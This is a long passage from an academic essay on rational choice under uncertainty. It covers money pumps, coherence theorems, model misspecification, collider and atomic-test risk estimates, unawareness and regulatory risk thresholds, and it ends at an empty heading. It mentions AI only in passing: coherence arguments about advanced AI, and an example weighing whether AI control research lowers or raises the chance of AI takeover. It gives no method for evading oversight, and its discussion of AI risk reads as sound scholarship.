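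Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that such an agent lets past costs affect its choices. Suppose it can bet on either red or black, and can pay a fee to win on yellow as well. With a fee of $30, its best plan is to pay and bet on "black or yellow", which is worth $67 − $30 = $37. With a fee of $40, that plan is worth only $27, so the agent keeps its money and bets on red, worth $33. If the agent then learns that the ball isn't yellow, it has the same evidence and the same choice between red and black in both cases, but it chooses black if it has paid the $30 and red if it has paid nothing.

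Siniscalchi shares some of these misgivings but finds nothing inconsistent in the approach. He describes three things an agent can't always combine: having an unrestricted dislike of unknown probabilities, carrying out its original plans, and choosing by looking only at what might still happen. An expected-utility maximiser gives up the first, an agent that plans around its later choices gives up the second, and an agent that sticks to its plan gives up the third. There are also compromises, such as limiting how an agent may treat unknown probabilities so that its plans and later choices agree.

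### Whether a theorem rules out every alternative

Some writers on AI safety make the stronger claim that *coherence theorems* prove that any agent that doesn't maximise expected utility will make dominated choices in some situations. They conclude that advanced AI systems will maximise expected utility, because such systems will not waste resources this way.

The theorems they usually cite do not prove this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and Savage's theorem identify which preferences fit expected utility and are not about losses. The Dutch book theorem is about losses, but it applies to an agent's betting prices, not its preferences in general. The complete class theorem shows that certain strategies are dominated, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

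Completeness is the most important gap. Under Bewley's unanimity rule, with a set of probabilities from 0.985 to 0.999, the agent has no preference between going ahead with the project in the standard example and holding back, or between going ahead and paying 1 to hold back. If it starts out holding back, swaps this for the project, and then pays 1 to return to holding back, it ends up where it started with 1 less.

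But the agent's preferences permitted these swaps without requiring them. It can avoid the loss by never choosing an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. For example, once it has traded away the option of holding back for free, it will not pay 1 to hold back. If its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the trades it will face, this policy protects it from every money pump for incomplete preferences and never makes it act against a preference.

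The philosopher Johan Gustafsson has given money-pump arguments for all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. Three of these arguments assume the remaining axiom, completeness. His argument for completeness assumes that what an agent may rationally choose depends only on the options still open to it. An agent that takes into account the options it has turned down violates this assumption.

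One objection is that some theorems do show that agents can be exploited. For example, it is easy to prove that an agent willing to pay for each step around a circle of options can lose money without limit. But this result rules out only circular preferences, which falls far short of showing that agents must maximise expected utility.

*Why you must maximize expected utility* raises a more serious objection to choices that depend on the past. If someone wants to save as many lives as possible and must choose between plans with different chances of saving different numbers of people, it would be strange for the better plan at 12:01 to depend on which options she had at 11:59. Someone who chose this way might never lose money to a money pump, but she would have no consistent aim.

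The policy is also less helpful to agents that follow maximin or Buchak's theory, whose preferences are complete. When the maximin agent learns that the ball is not yellow, it strictly prefers red. If it has paid $1 for "black or yellow", the policy requires it to keep black, because switching would leave it with something worse than the free bet it turned down. To follow the policy, it must then act against its present preference.

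An agent that maximises expected utility may still have a built-in limit on its actions, because its utility function can cover those actions as well as the resulting state of the world. For example, a trading program could assign a utility of 1 to making the trade a profit-maximising trader would make, if that trade is legal, and to making no trade if it isn't. The program would maximise expected utility and could still be useful, but it wouldn't break the law however large the profit.

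This flexibility makes it harder to infer any particular kind of behaviour from coherence. A robot that only twitches maximises a utility function that gives twitching the highest value. A common reply is that developers train AI systems on results, which tends to remove habits such as paying for a series of trades that ends where it began. That may be true of training, but it doesn't show that every rational agent must maximise expected utility.

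### Whether a decision theory would choose itself

Pettigrew thinks that money pumps and similar arguments prove little by themselves. They show that a rule does badly in one series of decisions, but the rule might do well enough in others to make up for that. Weighing the good cases against the bad ones is itself a decision under uncertainty, so a critic who used expected utility to do it would be assuming what the argument was meant to prove.

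Pettigrew therefore judges each theory by its own standard. Suppose an agent doesn't know which decision it will face and has to choose a decision theory in advance. A theory is *self-recommending* if an agent that used it to make this choice could choose that same theory. He argues that a theory that isn't self-recommending can't be correct, because using the correct theory of rational choice can't be irrational.

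Expected utility passes. Let μ(D) be the probability of facing decision D, and let T(D) be the act that some other theory T would select in it. Then

Σ μ(D) × max_A EU(A) ≥ Σ μ(D) × EU(T(D)),

where each sum is over the possible decisions. In every decision, the act with the highest expected utility is at least as good as the act selected by T, so the average over all decisions is at least as good too.

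Pettigrew's rain example can be adapted to show how maximin expected utility fails. Suppose the agent will face only one of the two choices, each with a probability of 1/2, and its set for rain runs from 0.3 to 0.7. Under maximin, it will take the certain 1 whichever choice it faces. If it instead used the midpoint of its set, 0.5, as a single credence and maximised expected utility, it would gamble. Before it knows which choice it will face, gambling has an expected utility of

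0.5 × 3p + 0.5 × 3(1 − p) = 1.5,

whatever the chance of rain, p. The lowest expected utility of the midpoint method is therefore 1.5, and that of maximin is 1. By the maximin standard, the agent should not use maximin.

Pettigrew's own calculations cover choices between two acts with two possible states, where each of the four payoffs is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1.

| Theory | Result |
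|---|---|
| Expected utility | Passes |
| Maximin over a set of probabilities | Fails for many sets, including 0.1 to 0.3 |
| Unanimity over a set of probabilities | Fails for the sets tested |
| Midpoint of a set, used as a single credence | Passes |
| Buchak's theory, r(p) = p² | Fails |
| Worst outcome only, without probabilities | Passes |

Under Buchak's theory, an agent with the risk function r(p) = p² would rather use a less cautious one, such as p^1.5, but would not switch to expected utility, where r(p) = p. Whether the agent prefers more or less caution depends on which decisions it expects to face. If it expects only to decide whether to buy a bet, and some prices are more likely than others, it can prefer a slightly more cautious function. Pettigrew found no risk function other than r(p) = p that an agent using it would not want to replace, but he has not proved that there is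 none.

Ranking acts by their worst outcome passes the test because the worst possible result is a decision in which every act yields 0, and no theory can do better there. A theory that permitted every act would also pass, so passing is weak evidence that a theory is right, though failing can count against it.

The midpoint method removes most of the caution that an agent's set of probabilities was meant to provide. In the standard example, where the set runs from 0.985 to 0.999, the agent goes ahead, just as it would with a single credence of 0.992.

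A defender of maximin can question how much authority the advance judgment should have. In the rain example, the doubt about p cancels out only while the agent doesn't know which choice it will face. Once it knows, the doubt matters again, and the agent prefers the certain 1. The preference reverses for the same reason as in Ellsberg's urn. Pettigrew's test avoids a series of decisions about bets, but the agent must still judge its later choice from an earlier position.

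### Whether rationality requires consistency over time

Al-Najjar and Weinstein borrow a test from Gilboa and Schmeidler, under which a choice is rational if the person who made it would not regret it after hearing the analysis explained. They expect anyone who sees the urn example worked through to be embarrassed and give up the usual Ellsberg preferences. They explain those preferences as a misapplied habit. In ordinary life, it is sensible to avoid unknown odds because the person offering a bet may have fixed them, but nobody is manipulating the urn in the experiment.

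Siniscalchi accepts the test but denies that everyone would fail it. He thinks that if people keep the same preferences after reflection, their critics are only expressing a taste for consistency. Researchers could show people the two-step urn, explain the loss, and count how many change their minds. In earlier experiments, people judged probabilities more accurately when they could discuss a problem or earn money for the right answer. But even if nearly everyone changed their minds about the urn, someone could still ask whether the few who didn't were making a mistake.

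Some philosophers deny that rational choices must be consistent over time. They treat a person at different times as something like different people, and a group can lose money even if all its members are rational. This view is hard to accept for a firm or ministry, which bears the combined result of its decisions no matter who made each one.

To show that an added threshold is always irrational, a critic needs the stronger view, that a rational agent must keep to its plans and ignore options that are no longer open. If consistency is only one good among others, the size of the loss matters. Hill takes this second view, and thinks expected utility's trouble with severe uncertainty outweighs any advantage it has in a series of choices. In the standard example, the agent makes one decision and learns nothing partway through, so none of these traps can arise, and the agent gives up an expected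 gain of 4.95 if a threshold makes it hold back. An agent that will receive evidence between decisions has more to lose. It can avoid a sure loss by using maximin to choose a complete plan at the start and then keeping to it, but it must be willing to carry out steps that it would no longer choose.

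## Can the chance that the whole model is wrong be included in the calculation?

An agent can make consistent plans from a false model of the world. Defenders of expected utility reply that doubt about a model is one more probability, so the agent can average over the models it knows and add a term for the chance that all of them are wrong. Finding numbers for this term is much harder than writing it down.

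### A formula for flawed arguments

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an expert who puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion has only given its chance if the expert's argument is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the disaster has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening if it is. Then

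P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶.

This is about a thousand times the expert's figure, and 99.9% of it comes from the possible flaw. If a project gains 10 when it is safe and loses 100 million when it is not, the expected value of going ahead is about 9.9 using the expert's figure and about −90 using the corrected one.

The correction matters much less when the claimed risk is larger. Suppose the 0.5% chance of harm in the standard example assumes that the argument is sound, and there is a 1% chance that it is flawed. The agent should still go ahead unless the chance of harm given a flaw is above about 50%.

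Ord and colleagues also apply the formula to their own argument. Someone who is 90% sure that the argument is wrong, and that the expert's figure should stand, still has to put the chance of disaster at about one in ten million, which is a hundred times the expert's figure.

### Particle colliders

Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory, some people feared that it might create a clump of "strange matter" that would convert the whole Earth into strange matter. Physicists answered that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon or the stars. One team used this argument to put the risk below two in a billion per year of operation. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in the team's paper. If each had a one-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, more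 than a million times the claimed risk.

In 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in the argument. People can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and put the risk below one in a trillion per year, so the flaw had not hidden a serious danger.

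Physicists also misjudged what their figures implied. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, quotes a second team that called the first team's bound 100 million times lower than safety required. A bound 100 million times higher would have allowed a high chance of destroying the Earth within five years. The second team withdrew the claim after Kent criticised it. Its own most cautious bound, one in 100,000 over ten years, allowed for an expected 60,000 deaths. Kent adds that these figures are upper bounds, not estimates, so the actual risk could be far lower.

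The Large Hadron Collider near Geneva raised similar fears about black holes. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of odds below 10⁻⁴⁰. At that level, practically all the risk comes from possible flaws in the reasoning behind the estimate. Ord and colleagues supposed that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the collider. Since a disaster would kill 6.5 billion people, its probability would have to be below about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Even if the chance of a flaw were only one in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. Ord and colleagues thought that figure too low to assume without further argument.

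But such an argument may not be hard to find. Kent lists five conditions for a strange-matter disaster, including that strange matter is stable, that negatively charged clumps of it can exist, and that the collider can make them. If each condition had a 10% chance of holding given the ones before it, the chance of all five holding would be one in 100,000, even without the evidence from cosmic rays. The chance of disaster if an argument is flawed therefore depends on which argument it is and what other evidence remains. The safety case for the Large Hadron Collider also had several fallback arguments. Any black holes it made should evaporate. If they don't, they should keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced charged ones that stopped inside the Earth. If that is wrong too, the survival of dense stars limits how fast a black hole could grow.

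### Igniting the atmosphere

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller wondered whether an atomic bomb could start a runaway fusion reaction between nitrogen nuclei in the air. Hans Bethe worked through the problem. He told Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, that he had found this incredibly unlikely, and that by the first test in 1945 he was completely certain it would not happen. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes a 1946 report by three of the project's scientists, who calculated that the air would always lose more energy as radiation than the reactions released. Kent notes that the three scientists still admitted a "distant probability" that the reaction could spread in some more complicated way.

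The calculation gave no probability of disaster. Yet Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, reportedly said years later that he would have stopped the test if the chance had been above three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. Kent found no basis in the 1946 report for deriving such a number. Bethe thought Compton had made the figure up and that it was far too high.

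Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, is less confident than Bethe. Wartime secrecy ruled out any external review, and the scientists had a strong motive to find the bomb safe. In 1954, scientists from the same laboratory expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test to yield 5 megatons. They had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute to the explosion, but it did, and the yield was 15 megatons.

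If the 1942 calculation had a 1% chance of a major error, Compton's limit would have required the chance of ignition given such an error to be below 3 in 10,000. It may well have been, since an error as large as the one in 1954 would not necessarily have been enough to ignite the air. But nobody has a record of similar calculations from which to estimate how often a major error leads to disaster.

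### Where the last two numbers come from

Error rates in research and medicine give some evidence of how often arguments are flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all were scrutinised as closely as those in the top journals. Hospital staff give the wrong dose of a drug about 1–2% of the time. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, though most of these came from rounding or copying. The chance of a flaw could therefore be from one in a thousand to one in ten, depending on how serious a flaw must be to count and which arguments are considered similar.

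The chance of disaster if the model is flawed is much harder to estimate than the chance of a flaw, and it has a larger effect on the result. An expert might put the risk of disaster at one in a billion, with a 0.1% chance that the model behind that figure is flawed. The total risk is then about one in 10,000 if a flaw makes disaster 10% likely, and one in 500 million if a flaw makes the chance of disaster one in a million. Expected-utility maximisation can use either estimate of the risk given a flaw, but the decision then depends on the number with the least evidence behind it.

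The same reasoning can favour reckless spending. *Model Uncertainty, Pascalian Reasoning and Utilitarianism* describes a model which implies that a billion-dollar project would save 10²⁰ years of healthy life. A critic thinks the model is wrong, but can hardly be more than 99.999% sure. Even at that confidence, the project has an expected value of a million years of healthy life per dollar. This is another case of fanaticism, except that the tiny probability is the chance that a model is right, not the chance of an outcome.

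### Small worlds and catch-all hypotheses

Savage expected people to reason about a *small world*, a set of states that leaves out most of what could matter. In the standard example, the state "not safe" may cover both a mild accident that loses 100 and a severe one that loses 10,000. The single figure of −1,000 is then right only if one accident in 11 is severe. Savage's remedy is to add states, but this helps only if the agent knows there are two kinds of accident.

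The agent can cover possibilities it has not thought of by adding a *catch-all hypothesis*, which is true whenever all the agent's other hypotheses are false. "The argument is flawed" is a hypothesis of this kind. Suppose the agent gives the catch-all a credence of 0.02 and otherwise trusts its figure of 0.995. It should go ahead if the chance of harm under the catch-all is below about 25%. But the catch-all doesn't describe any particular way the world might be, so the agent can't derive that chance from it.

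For the same reason, the agent can't easily learn whether the catch-all is true. Suppose the agent sees 100 similar projects succeed, which has a probability of about 0.61 if its model is right. If the catch-all means a 25% chance of harm every time, the successes practically rule it out. But if the catch-all means a danger that appears only in conditions the 100 projects never met, the successes were certain, and the agent's credence in the catch-all should rise from 2% to about 3.3%.

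### When every hypothesis is false

In *Better together?*, Jacob, Murray and colleagues (2017) call a statistical model *misspecified* if no values of its parameters make it match the process that produced the data. Misspecification may do no harm, depending on what the model is used to estimate. In *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions*, Watson and Holmes (2014) imagine a statistician who fits a normal distribution to data from an exponential one, which has a much longer upper tail. With enough data, the statistician will estimate the average well, but may badly misjudge the chance that a value falls in a particular range.

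Suppose the load on a part averages 1, with a standard deviation of 1, and the part breaks at a load above 5. The chance of a break is about 1 in 30,000 if the load follows a normal distribution and 1 in 150 if it follows an exponential one. More data would give more precise estimates of the average and standard deviation, but if the load is in fact exponential, the normal model would still understate the chance of a break by a factor of about 200. Simeone notes that assuming a particular form for a model reduces the amount of data an agent needs, but can introduce a bias that more data won't remove.

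An error in one part of a model can also spread to other parts. Drug researchers usually understand how the body processes a drug better than how the drug affects the body. If they fit both parts together, mistakes about the drug's effects can distort their estimates of its concentration. Some therefore stop the data on effects from influencing those estimates, and Jacob and colleagues give examples in which this separation works better than fitting the parts together. I. J. Good's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it uses the agent's own probabilities to calculate the value of evidence. If those probabilities come from a misspecified model, using more evidence can lead to worse decisions.

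It is also unclear what a credence of 0.9 in a model means if the agent knows that all its models are false. Ord and colleagues suggest asking whether a model is *adequate*, meaning accurate enough for the purpose, instead of whether it is correct. An engineer can be 90% sure that Newton's mechanics is adequate for a bridge. This gives the credence a clear meaning, but the engineer still needs to estimate the chance of collapse if the model is inadequate.

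### Unawareness

*Unawareness* goes further than uncertainty, because an agent may never have thought of some outcomes and may think of others too vaguely to value them. In *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, DiGiovanni (2025) argues that this can make options incomparable for people who want to do the most good for everyone, everywhere and at all times.

DiGiovanni represents such a person's beliefs with a set of probability functions over more specific versions of each hypothesis, including the catch-all. As in Bewley's unanimity rule, one act is better than another only if it has higher expected utility under every function. Suppose the agent in the standard example has a credence of 0.02 in the catch-all and knows only that, if it is true, going ahead is between 500 worse and 500 better than holding back. Overall, going ahead is then between 5.1 worse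 and 14.9 better than holding back, so neither option is better.

DiGiovanni's reason for such a wide range is that people don't discover possibilities at random. Someone who likes to act may find it easier to think of reasons a plan would work, and friends and reading habits also affect which dangers come to mind. The dangers a person knows about are therefore a biased sample of all dangers, and nobody knows how large the bias is or which way it goes. In his main example, someone is considering research on AI control, which aims to keep AI systems from doing damage. The research might lower the chance that AI takes over by two percentage points, or raise it by one if it makes companies complacent. DiGiovanni admits he made these figures up, and says nobody has grounds for more precise ones.

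William MacAskill and Nate Soares have replied that unknown effects should cancel out, since people have no idea whether they are good or bad. DiGiovanni (2026) answers in *Cluelessness* that not knowing this is different from knowing that the good and bad effects balance. If someone discovers a new way for a plan to backfire, that should change her view of the dangers she still hasn't thought of, so she can no longer assume that the unknown effects cancel out.

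Another reply is that people have to choose anyway. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares AI risk with the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster, argues that people must make do with rough and contested probabilities whenever doing nothing is just another option. DiGiovanni accepts that people must choose, but denies that this gives them a reason to favour either option. His answer is fair, but a ministry still needs some way to decide. He suggests that it could rely on other values, such as honesty or compassion.

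Richard Ngo objects that ordinary decisions also involve vague models and unforeseen effects, yet people are not clueless about them. DiGiovanni replies that in ordinary decisions, people understand how things work and have a record of success, so the details they leave out rarely change the answer. This seems right, and it limits his conclusion, because an engineer who has built 200 similar pumps has good reason to keep the range for the catch-all narrow. *The Train to Arbitraryland* uses simplified hypothetical choices to argue against the most radical reading of DiGiovanni's view as implausible. On that reading, no act is ever better than another for an impartial altruist.

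*Bracketing* is a proposal for recovering some guidance while accepting much of the argument. *Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, 2026) describes one version, in which the agent sets aside everyone for whom it is unclear which option is better, then compares the effects on everyone else. This lets a donor count the patients a clinic will treat and leave out the clinic's unknowable effects on distant generations. It would be dangerous as a safety rule, because the people it leaves out could include those most at risk from an unforeseen disaster.

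Even if DiGiovanni is right, unawareness doesn't by itself support caution, since an agent that can't compare two options has no more reason to hold back than to go ahead.

### A pessimistic prior or a separate rule

An agent can stay within expected utility and assume that the catch-all is bad news, much as the Golden Handcuffs agent does with its pessimistic prior. Or it can add a separate rule. Watson and Holmes describe one way to build the set of probabilities for such a rule, called *ε-contamination*. The set contains every function of the form

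(1 − ε) × p₀ + ε × q,

where p₀ is the agent's own model, ε is how much the agent distrusts it, and q can be any function in some chosen class. If q can be anything at all, the lowest expected utility of going ahead in the standard example is

(1 − ε) × 4.95 − ε × 1,000.

Under maximin, the agent holds back if ε is above about 0.5%. An expected-utility maximiser would do the same calculation and reach the same decision if it gave the catch-all a credence of ε and assumed that harm was certain if the catch-all was true.

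The two approaches can lead to different decisions when the agent faces other choices. Suppose ε is 1%, and someone offers the agent a bet that pays 1,000 if the project is unsafe. The agent with the pessimistic prior thinks harm has a probability of about 1.5%, and would pay up to 14.95. The maximin agent would pay at most 4.95, because the worst case for this bet is that the project is safe. The first agent uses the same pessimistic probability in every decision, while the second assumes whatever would be worst for the act it is considering.

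The separate rule sometimes selects an act that would not maximise expected utility under any single prior. Suppose an unforeseen danger, again with a probability of 1%, would result in a utility of −1,000 either if the agent goes ahead or if it holds back, and the agent can't tell which. A third option has a utility of −4 whatever happens. The lowest expected utility is about −5.1 for going ahead, −10 for holding back and −4 for the third option, so maximin selects the third. An expected-utility maximiser would choose the third option only if it put the chance that the danger comes from going ahead above 89%, to rule out going ahead, and also below 60%, to rule out holding back, which is impossible.

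A defender of expected utility can fairly call this a waste of money. Tossing a coin between going ahead and holding back would have an expected utility of about −2.5 wherever the danger lay, better than −4. If the agent can randomise like this, John von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that its best choice under maximin also maximises expected utility for some prior. But that prior depends on which options are available, whereas an expected-utility maximiser must use the same prior for every decision.

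Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2020), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, propose a less extreme rule for an agent that suspects all its models are wrong. The agent considers every probability function, but adds a penalty for distance from its own models, so that far-fetched functions count for less:

V(A) = min over p of [EUₚ(A) + λ × (distance from p to the nearest model)].

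The distance can be the KL divergence, and a lower λ means more fear of misspecification. With the single model in the standard example, going ahead is worth about 1.3 if λ is 1,000 and −6.1 if λ is 500, and the decision switches at a λ of about 808. When there is only one model, this rule ranks acts exactly as expected utility would with a more sharply curved utility function. The penalty is infinite for any probability distribution that gives a positive probability to an outcome that all the agent's models rule out, so no value of λ can protect the agent from such an outcome.

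A separate rule therefore needs numbers that are just as hard to find. The agent can't tell from its data whether λ should be 500 or 1,000, and ε is the same number as the chance of a flaw. Maximin assumes the worst instead of estimating the chance of disaster given a flaw, but someone still has to decide which disasters to allow for, and whether they could also follow from holding back. If an unforeseen loss of 1,000 could follow from either act, and the third option isn't available, the maximin agent in the last example goes ahead, just as it would if it trusted its model completely.

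Ord and colleagues faced the same issue when critics said that their formula would forbid even dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that this won't destroy the world. They replied that *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel. A collider is different because people can describe ways that switching it on might be dangerous, while leaving it off has no obvious comparable dangers. With either approach, the agent has to judge how much more dangerous it is to go ahead than to hold back when its model is wrong.

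More evidence can make that judgment less important. If two independent arguments for safety each have a 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in 10,000. In the standard example, the agent should then go ahead under either approach, even if it assumes harm is certain when both arguments are flawed. But the arguments have to be independent, and two teams that rely on the same theory can easily make the same mistake.

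## How a threshold could be set, and what happens when it is applied many times

An agent with a safety threshold needs to know what number to use and whether it covers a single act, a year's work or everything the agent will ever do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a common complaint that any such number looks arbitrary. For example, a limit of 0.1% on an act's chance of killing an innocent person seems no easier to justify than a limit of 0.2% or 0.01%.

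### Where the number could come from

The least arbitrary threshold is the break-even probability, which depends on the possible gain and loss. In the standard example, where success is worth 10, the highest acceptable chance of harm is about 1%. It would be about 0.1% if success were worth 1, and about 9% if success were worth 100. A single limit for all projects would therefore be too strict for some and too lax for others. An agent can avoid this by adjusting its limit to each project, but then it is just maximising expected utility.

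An agent can instead set the threshold according to how cautious it is. With Buchak's risk function r(p) = p², it would accept at most about a 0.5% chance of harm in the standard example. With Hill's cautiousness coefficient, each agent similarly decides how much confidence it needs. This approach works well enough for someone who risks only her own money, but poorly when the owner of a chemical plant sets the threshold for neighbours who may be more cautious than she is.

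Smith agrees with Chad Lee-Stronach that the threshold for ignoring a risk can vary between decisions, depending on the moral stakes and on how much time and money the agent has. But the more closely the threshold follows the stakes, the more it resembles a break-even probability.

A society can also set the threshold by convention, as it does with speed limits. Adler (2007), in *Why De Minimis?*, describes low-probability thresholds as widespread in United States risk regulation. Everyone knows a conventional limit in advance and can check whether others keep to it. The drawback is that people may have grown used to a risk they shouldn't accept, or may fear one that is harmless.

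### British limits on industrial risk

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) developed its limits after a public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. In his 1986 report, Sir Frank Layfield recommended that the regulator publish guidelines on the "tolerable" risk to workers and the public. According to HSE, this way of talking about industrial risk was new. Layfield thought public opinion should underlie the evaluation of risk, and that people had too little information to understand how nuclear safety was regulated.

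HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* extended the approach to other industries in 2001. It sorts risks into three bands by an individual's annual chance of death.

| Band | Workers | Members of the public |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 |
| Tolerable, if as low as reasonably practicable | Between the limits | Between the limits |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Below 1 in a million |

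The upper limit for workers is close to the risk that people in the most dangerous ordinary jobs already faced. The limit for the public is ten times stricter because other people impose the risk on them. One in a million is very small compared with the risks of everyday life. All three numbers are therefore based mainly on the risks people already tolerate. The European ALARA Network's *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks* adds two considerations behind the bands: greater safety means giving up some benefits, and society may want to control risks that offend its sense of fairness.

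In the middle band, the regulator compares costs and benefits but weights the comparison towards safety. An operator has to keep adding precautions until the next one would cost grossly more than it is worth. Suppose a safeguard in the standard example costs 7 and removes the whole 0.5% chance of harm, which is worth 5. An agent that maximises expected utility would go ahead without it. If "grossly" means more than twice as much, the agent has to buy it, which lowers the project's value from 4.95 to 3.

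A government taskforce led by John Fingleton proposed changing both the test and who sets the limits. Its *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) blamed an overly conservative culture for disproportionate decisions, and argued that the government, not individual regulators, should define how much risk is tolerable. The law firm Burges Salmon quotes its proposal to judge precautions by whether they are proportionate, instead of whether their cost is *grossly* disproportionate. That would bring the middle band closer to expected utility. Nuclear Engineering International's *UK overhauls nuclear regulation* reports that the government is adopting all the recommendations and expects to complete the reforms by the end of 2027. An operator may then no longer have to buy the same safeguards, even though the physical risks from its reactor are unchanged.

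### How small risks add up

Suppose an agent accepts any act with at most a 0.1% chance of disaster, and performs 1,000 such acts with independent risks. The chance of at least one disaster is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

The agent would have to limit the risk from each act to about one in a million to keep the total chance at 0.1%. The same arithmetic applies to annual limits. A worker who spends 40 years at HSE's upper limit has about a 4% chance of dying from the job.

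Accumulated risk poses no special problem for expected-utility maximisation. If each of the 1,000 acts gains 10 when it succeeds and loses 1,000 when it fails, each has an expected utility of 8.99, and together they have an expected utility of 8,990. The agent should expect about one failure, but the gains from the other acts outweigh that loss. Even if the first failure ended the series, the expected utility of the series would still be about 5,680. A problem arises when an agent treats crossing a fixed threshold as decisive, because the acts can cross it together even if none crosses it alone.

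Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, used this to attack absolute prohibitions that apply only above some level of risk (this is Michael Smith, not the Martin Smith of the normic rule). In their example, two skiers are coming down a mountain by different paths, and each will set off an avalanche that kills a different group of ten people unless you shoot that skier. You believe that you ought to kill someone who is deliberately attacking others, but must never kill someone who endangers them unknowingly. You can't tell which kind either skier is.

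Suppose you may shoot if the chance of killing an innocent person is below 5%, and each of two skiers independently has a 4% chance of being innocent. You may then shoot the first skier, and you may shoot the second. But the chance that at least one of them is innocent is 1 − 0.96², or about 7.8%, so you may not shoot both.

One way to avoid this problem is to judge each shot separately and ignore the total risk. Jackson and Smith reply by supposing that you have only one bullet but can kill both skiers with it. This single act has a 7.8% chance of killing an innocent person, so the limit forbids it, even though it would allow two separate shots. The number of bullets hardly seems to matter morally.

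### Whole plans and budgets of risk

Another reply is to apply the limit to everything the agent does. Shooting the second skier is then wrong if you have already shot the first. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, tests this idea on criminal trials. Suppose it is always wrong to take more than a 5% risk of punishing an innocent person, and courts convict only when the chance of innocence is below 0.005%, a thousandth of that limit. After a million convictions at that level of risk, about 50 innocent people will have been punished, so a limit on the whole series would forbid the system. To satisfy it, the courts would have to be wrong less than about once in 20 million convictions.

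A limit on the risk of each plan also doesn't specify where one plan ends and the next begins. Suppose an agent accepts at most a 1% chance of disaster per plan. It can plan ten acts with a 0.1% risk each, carry them out, and plan ten more. Over a hundred such plans, the chance of disaster is 63%, though the agent would have refused the same 1,000 acts if it had considered them together at the start.

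Giving each agent a risk budget prevents this, as long as past risks still count against the budget. But the results can be strange, as in Huemer's example of juries. One jury might need to be only 95% sure of guilt, while another needs to be 99% sure because it has already convicted someone with a 4% chance of innocence. Two members of the same jury might need different levels of certainty because they have sat on different trials. If everyone shares one budget, each conviction anywhere in the country raises the standard of proof for the next.

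A budget also depends on who counts as one agent. A company that splits into ten subsidiaries could claim ten budgets for the same work. It is also unclear why past risks should count. If the first 500 acts have gone well, they can no longer cause a disaster, and the remaining 500 are as dangerous as they would be for an agent that had just started. But if past risks don't count, the budget never runs out.

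Neither reply includes a rule for which acts to group together. A regulator can decide this, for instance by setting a limit for each site and year, and can choose boundaries that are hard for companies to exploit. The grouping is then a convention, as is the threshold's value.

Huemer's own solution is to give up absolute priority and weight a possible wrong by its probability. Suppose killing an innocent skier is as bad as letting 30 people die. A 4% chance of doing so then counts as 1.2 deaths, which is less than the ten people saved by shooting. For two skiers, the risk counts as 2.4 deaths and shooting saves 20 people, so you should shoot both, whether you use one bullet or two. Grouping no longer matters because harms and benefits add up in the same way. Someone who believes in an absolute prohibition will reject this view, since it implies that you should also kill a person you know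 to be innocent if that would save more than 30 others.

### A limit for each person at risk

Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch answered Jackson and Smith by applying the limit to each possible victim's risk. Each skier has only a 4% chance of being killed while innocent, so their view permits shooting both. Criminal courts can also stay within the limit, because they can convict some innocent people every year without exposing any one person to a large risk.

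HSE's limits for individuals have the same structure and the same weakness. If each of five million people has a one-in-a-million chance of dying from some hazard, and the risks are independent, at least one death is more than 99% likely. Stefánsson and Lundgren (2020) object in *Against the De Minimis Principle* that a threshold for ignoring small risks will either exclude risks that should count, including the certain death of a person, or be unusable for ordinary people with limited information.

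Huemer gives a more extreme case. A soldier can end a just war, and save many more lives than it costs, in one of three ways:

- He can shoot one person who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian.
- He can bomb a building with 500 people in it. There is a 10% chance that they are all innocent civilians, and otherwise they are all enemy fighters.
- He can let a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million innocent civilians.

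If nobody may face more than a 10% risk of wrongful death, the soldier may not shoot the one person, but he may destroy a city, because each inhabitant of the ten cities has only a 10% chance of dying. The limit would also fail to protect someone against a series of small risks from different acts unless the agent added the risks together, which raises the question of grouping again.

HSE has a separate test for large accidents. It treats the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if it is above 1 in 5,000 per year. A test of this kind would rule out destroying the city, but the regulator has to choose another number and decide what counts as a single accident.

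### Thoma's moral proxy problem

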